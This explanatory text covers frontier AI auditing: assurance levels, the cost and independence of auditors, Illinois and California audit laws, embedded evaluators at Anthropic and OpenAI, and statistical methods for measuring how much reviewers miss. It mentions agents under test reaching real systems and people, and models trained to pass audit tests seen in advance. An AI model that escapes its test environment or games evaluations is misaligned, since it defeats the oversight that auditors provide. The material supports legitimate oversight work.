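*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of companies that develop the most advanced models. Each level describes how confident the auditor can be and what kinds of error or deception the audit could still miss.

| Level | Length and typical access | Should detect | Could miss | Rough cost |
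|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Practice that differs from the documents; anything hidden | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
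| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Compromised monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

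In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier model developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They acknowledge that their cost figures are loose estimates. Several co-authors work for organizations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits.

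The scale covers whole companies because a correct finding about one system can mislead readers about the company's other systems. For example, an auditor might examine a well-controlled public product and never see an internal tool with broader permissions.

The levels can be adapted to companies like the shop, though they aren't meant for them. A reviewer who reads only transcripts that the platform team selected is at roughly AAL-1. A reviewer who gets the log directly from the cloud provider and repeats some of the shop's tests would be closer to AAL-2. At AAL-4, the reviewer would have to assume that the platform team is trying to deceive them, and would need recorders the team can't access.

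Reviews don't always fit one level. Wijk and colleagues read far more internal transcripts at OpenAI than AAL-1 would usually include, but they had only six days on site and depended on OpenAI to select the data. A single label for their review would either understate its depth or overstate its coverage. Giving a level for each conclusion would be more useful.

### Cost, expertise, secrecy and who pays

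Price is a weak objection for large developers. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2% of that revenue. The same audit would probably be far too expensive for the shop, which would have to buy a narrower test, such as one of the approval step, and leave the rest to its internal auditor.

The shortage of experts is a more serious problem. Many of the people who understand frontier models hold shares in the companies that make them or worked there recently. These ties create conflicts of interest, but excluding everyone who has them could leave too few auditors. As a safeguard, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit. Recent employees could still contribute as subcontractors with a narrow technical task.

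A small industry also makes auditors financially dependent on their clients. Other fields often consider a firm's independence threatened if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Only six companies signed the White House accord on AI in September 2026. A firm that audited all six and had no other clients would get at least 17% of its fees from the largest, which exceeds both thresholds. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold might have to be higher for frontier AI, or that auditors could take other work.

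Even if payment by result is banned, an auditor may still soften a report to get next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues therefore require that someone other than the audited company pay for audits at AAL-3, and they call for urgent research into how to arrange this. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says the evaluators' problem is partly money, because they need a viable business model.

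Companies also have legal reasons to avoid a thorough audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's client guide, warns that an audit report can reveal weak controls to regulators and become evidence in a lawsuit. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, the rule that keeps many communications with lawyers confidential. This is ordinary legal advice, but if a company runs its incident investigations through its lawyers, privilege could keep the most useful records from the auditor.

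### What Illinois and California require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first US law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. In September 2026, California passed *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) and *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), which regulate auditors but don't require anyone to have an audit.

| | Illinois Act | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
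|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Developers of the largest models with yearly revenue above $500 million | Anyone who audits AI controls needed for compliance with California law | Nobody, but auditors can apply for official designation |
| Date | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Registration from 1 January 2029 | Criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| Independence | No financial interest on either side; no payment by result | No audits of one's own work; limits on recent employees of the audited company | No payment by result; no control by the assessed company |
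| Records | The developer keeps the full report while a model is in use, plus five years | The auditor keeps the supporting evidence for at least ten years | Poor documentation can count against an auditor |
| Sanction for a bad auditor | None in the audit section | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general | Suspension or loss of designation |

The audit under the Illinois Act checks whether the developer complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, including whether it followed its own framework. The report must assess internal controls, explain any material deviation, list the auditors and carry the lead auditor's signature. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that a similar signature requirement improved financial audits. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state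 level effort to regulate frontier AI*, only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Act requires developers to give the state only a redacted copy of the audit report, though Cooley writes that they must provide "the audit report". It also lets the developer redact the version that officials request. Officials who suspected a careless audit might therefore lack the evidence to prove it.

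The Act also lets a developer restrict auditors' note-taking and forbid them to copy, keep or remove material. This protects trade secrets but makes the audit hard to inspect later. AB 1405, by contrast, requires auditors to keep the documentation that supports their results. An auditor covered by both laws could leave the complete working papers sealed at the developer's office and take away a hash, so that a later inspector could check the papers against it.

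AB 1405 is better on documentation than on conflicts of interest. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while they take part in the audit, so an auditor could open negotiations the day after signing the report. The law is stricter with former employees, who may not audit a subject for which they had material responsibility at the company during the previous 12 months.

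Registration doesn't show that an auditor is competent, and California must display a statement that registration isn't an endorsement. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on an earlier draft of the law, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that a registry without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. The final law requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards where suitable ones exist. For agents, such standards mostly don't exist, so the objection is still fairly strong.

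SB 813 could fill part of this gap because the state has to develop criteria for expertise and independence, which would make designation resemble accreditation. However, Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary. In a court case over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under a recognized standard is relevant but not conclusive.

Neither state's audit provisions include regular inspection of finished audits, the PCAOB's most useful tool. California can investigate a registered auditor after a complaint, but most people affected by a bad audit will never see enough of it to complain. None of the three laws seems to cover a penetration test that the shop orders for its own purposes.

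### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Because either one is enough, a company could comply by having an evaluator test one model's abilities, without anyone examining the controls on its internal agents.

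On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic can't block METR's publications and can ask it to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are much better than those of the August review, which gave OpenAI the right to remove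 any non-public information.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organization SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers therefore need to know an evaluator's tier before they treat its silence as evidence that there is no problem.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, whereas METR is there by invitation. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal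 documents. He is right that they can't cover everything, but a small team that chooses its own topics could still learn more than a large team that reads only what the company selects.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the AI research organization Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four good choices but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and, according to Mowshowitz, didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the company will use this first phase as a step towards fulfilling that pledge.

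Evaluators' access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other staff may now hesitate to tell an evaluator where to look. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing exactly what its employees may tell evaluators. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

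### Planting violations to measure a reviewer

Rules about independence and access can't show how good a reviewer is. The shop can measure that by planting known violations, as it would for an AI assistant. Suppose somebody outside the review team adds 40 violations to a copy of the shop's records. The reviewer, who doesn't know which ones are planted, finds 32 of them and 24 real ones. If the real violations are equally hard to find, their total follows from the detection rate:

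`detection rate = 32 / 40 = 0.8`

`estimated real violations = 24 / 0.8 = 30`

The reviewer has probably missed about six violations. This estimate is likely too low, because people plant the kinds of violation they can imagine, and the reviewer is looking for the same kinds. If the reviewer finds only 40% of the real violations, the records contain 60 and the reviewer has missed 36.

The average can also hide a serious weakness. The 32 might be all 20 planted changes that had no approval and only 12 of the 20 that had approval but made no technical sense. This reviewer would be excellent at matching records but would often miss bad changes that had been approved, so the shop should calculate a separate rate for each kind of planted change.

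Like a test of a monitor, this one also needs harmless cases that look suspicious, such as a change whose approval is in a different ticket. Whoever plants the violations should give a hash of the full list to a third person beforehand, so that nobody can quietly drop the ones the reviewer missed. The violations should go only into copies of the audit trail, because false entries in the real one would damage the evidence.

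### Comparing two reviewers

The shop can also estimate what was missed without planting anything, by giving the same records to two reviewers who don't talk to each other. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 violations and the second finds 24, with 18 in common. The second found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, a detection rate of 60%. If 24 violations are 60% of the total, the total is 40:

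`estimated total = 30 * 24 / 18 = 40`

Together they found `30 + 24 - 18 = 36` different violations, so both missed about four. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. An approximate 95% interval for the total runs from 36 to 45, so up to nine violations could be undiscovered.

This works only if one reviewer is no more likely to find a violation when the other has also found it. The assumption fails badly if both use the same AI model to choose which transcripts to read. Suppose the records contain 100 violations, and the model never selects 60 of them because they are of a kind it doesn't recognize. The reviewers see only the other 40. The first finds 75% of these and the second 60%, independently of each other. They again find 30 and 24, with 18 in common, and the formula again gives 40. But this time they have missed 64 violations instead of four, and they can't tell this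 from the three counts.

Using different models would help, but not if the company had selected the transcripts, because neither reviewer could find a violation in a transcript they never received. If the reviewers divide the work, the estimate will be too high instead. For example, if the first concentrates on transcripts from spring and the second on those from autumn, they might both find only six of the same violations, and the formula would give a total of 120.

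A person can check for a shared blind spot by reading some of the records that neither reviewer flagged. Suppose the 36 discovered violations are among the shop's 1,200 database changes, with at most one violation per change. That leaves 1,164 unflagged changes, and the person reads a random 100 of them. The chance of seeing no violations is about 0.3% if 64 remain and about 70% if four remain. A clean sample would therefore be strong evidence against a large blind spot, provided the person would recognize a violation.

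### Testers as privileged users

Penetration testers need close supervision too, because they hold working keys, know the system's weaknesses and deliberately make the agent misbehave. In the Irregular and AISI evaluations, agents under test reached real systems and people. The usual controls on administrators should apply to testers.

Each tester and each test agent needs a separate key that works only in the test copy and expires when the test ends. Before the test begins, the shop should confirm that the live system refuses a harmless request made with each key. Separate keys also help the security team distinguish the test from a real attack. If somebody makes an unapproved change during the test with a key that wasn't issued for it, the team shouldn't assume the change was part of the exercise.

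Someone other than the testers should keep the log of the testers' actions. At the shop, the internal auditor could receive this log directly from the cloud provider and compare it with the testers' report. If the report lists 100 failed attacks and the log contains only 12, the upper bound on the attack's success rate rises from 3% to 22%. The log could also show successful attacks that the testers left out.

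Someone who didn't build the test range should check it from the inside. At the start of each run, they should try to reach the internet and the live database, and they should repeat both checks during the run in case a route opens later. Fictional targets should have web addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, so that none of the addresses can belong to a real company.

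The testers' files are also sensitive, because a penetration test report lists ways to break into the company's systems. GovBuddy's text of SB 813 lists cybersecurity lapses among the reasons to suspend an auditor. To protect such material, Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored company laptops, work on the company's premises, or "clean rooms", which are isolated environments for reading confidential data.

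However, these safeguards can let the audited company watch its auditors. If a developer sees the test questions in advance, it can train its model to pass the test. A company can usually see what people do on laptops it manages, so an agreement like METR's with Anthropic should state who may read the laptops' logs and when. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that hide the company's secrets from outsiders and the auditors' tests from the company. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and AISI, but so far only on small systems that weren't in production.
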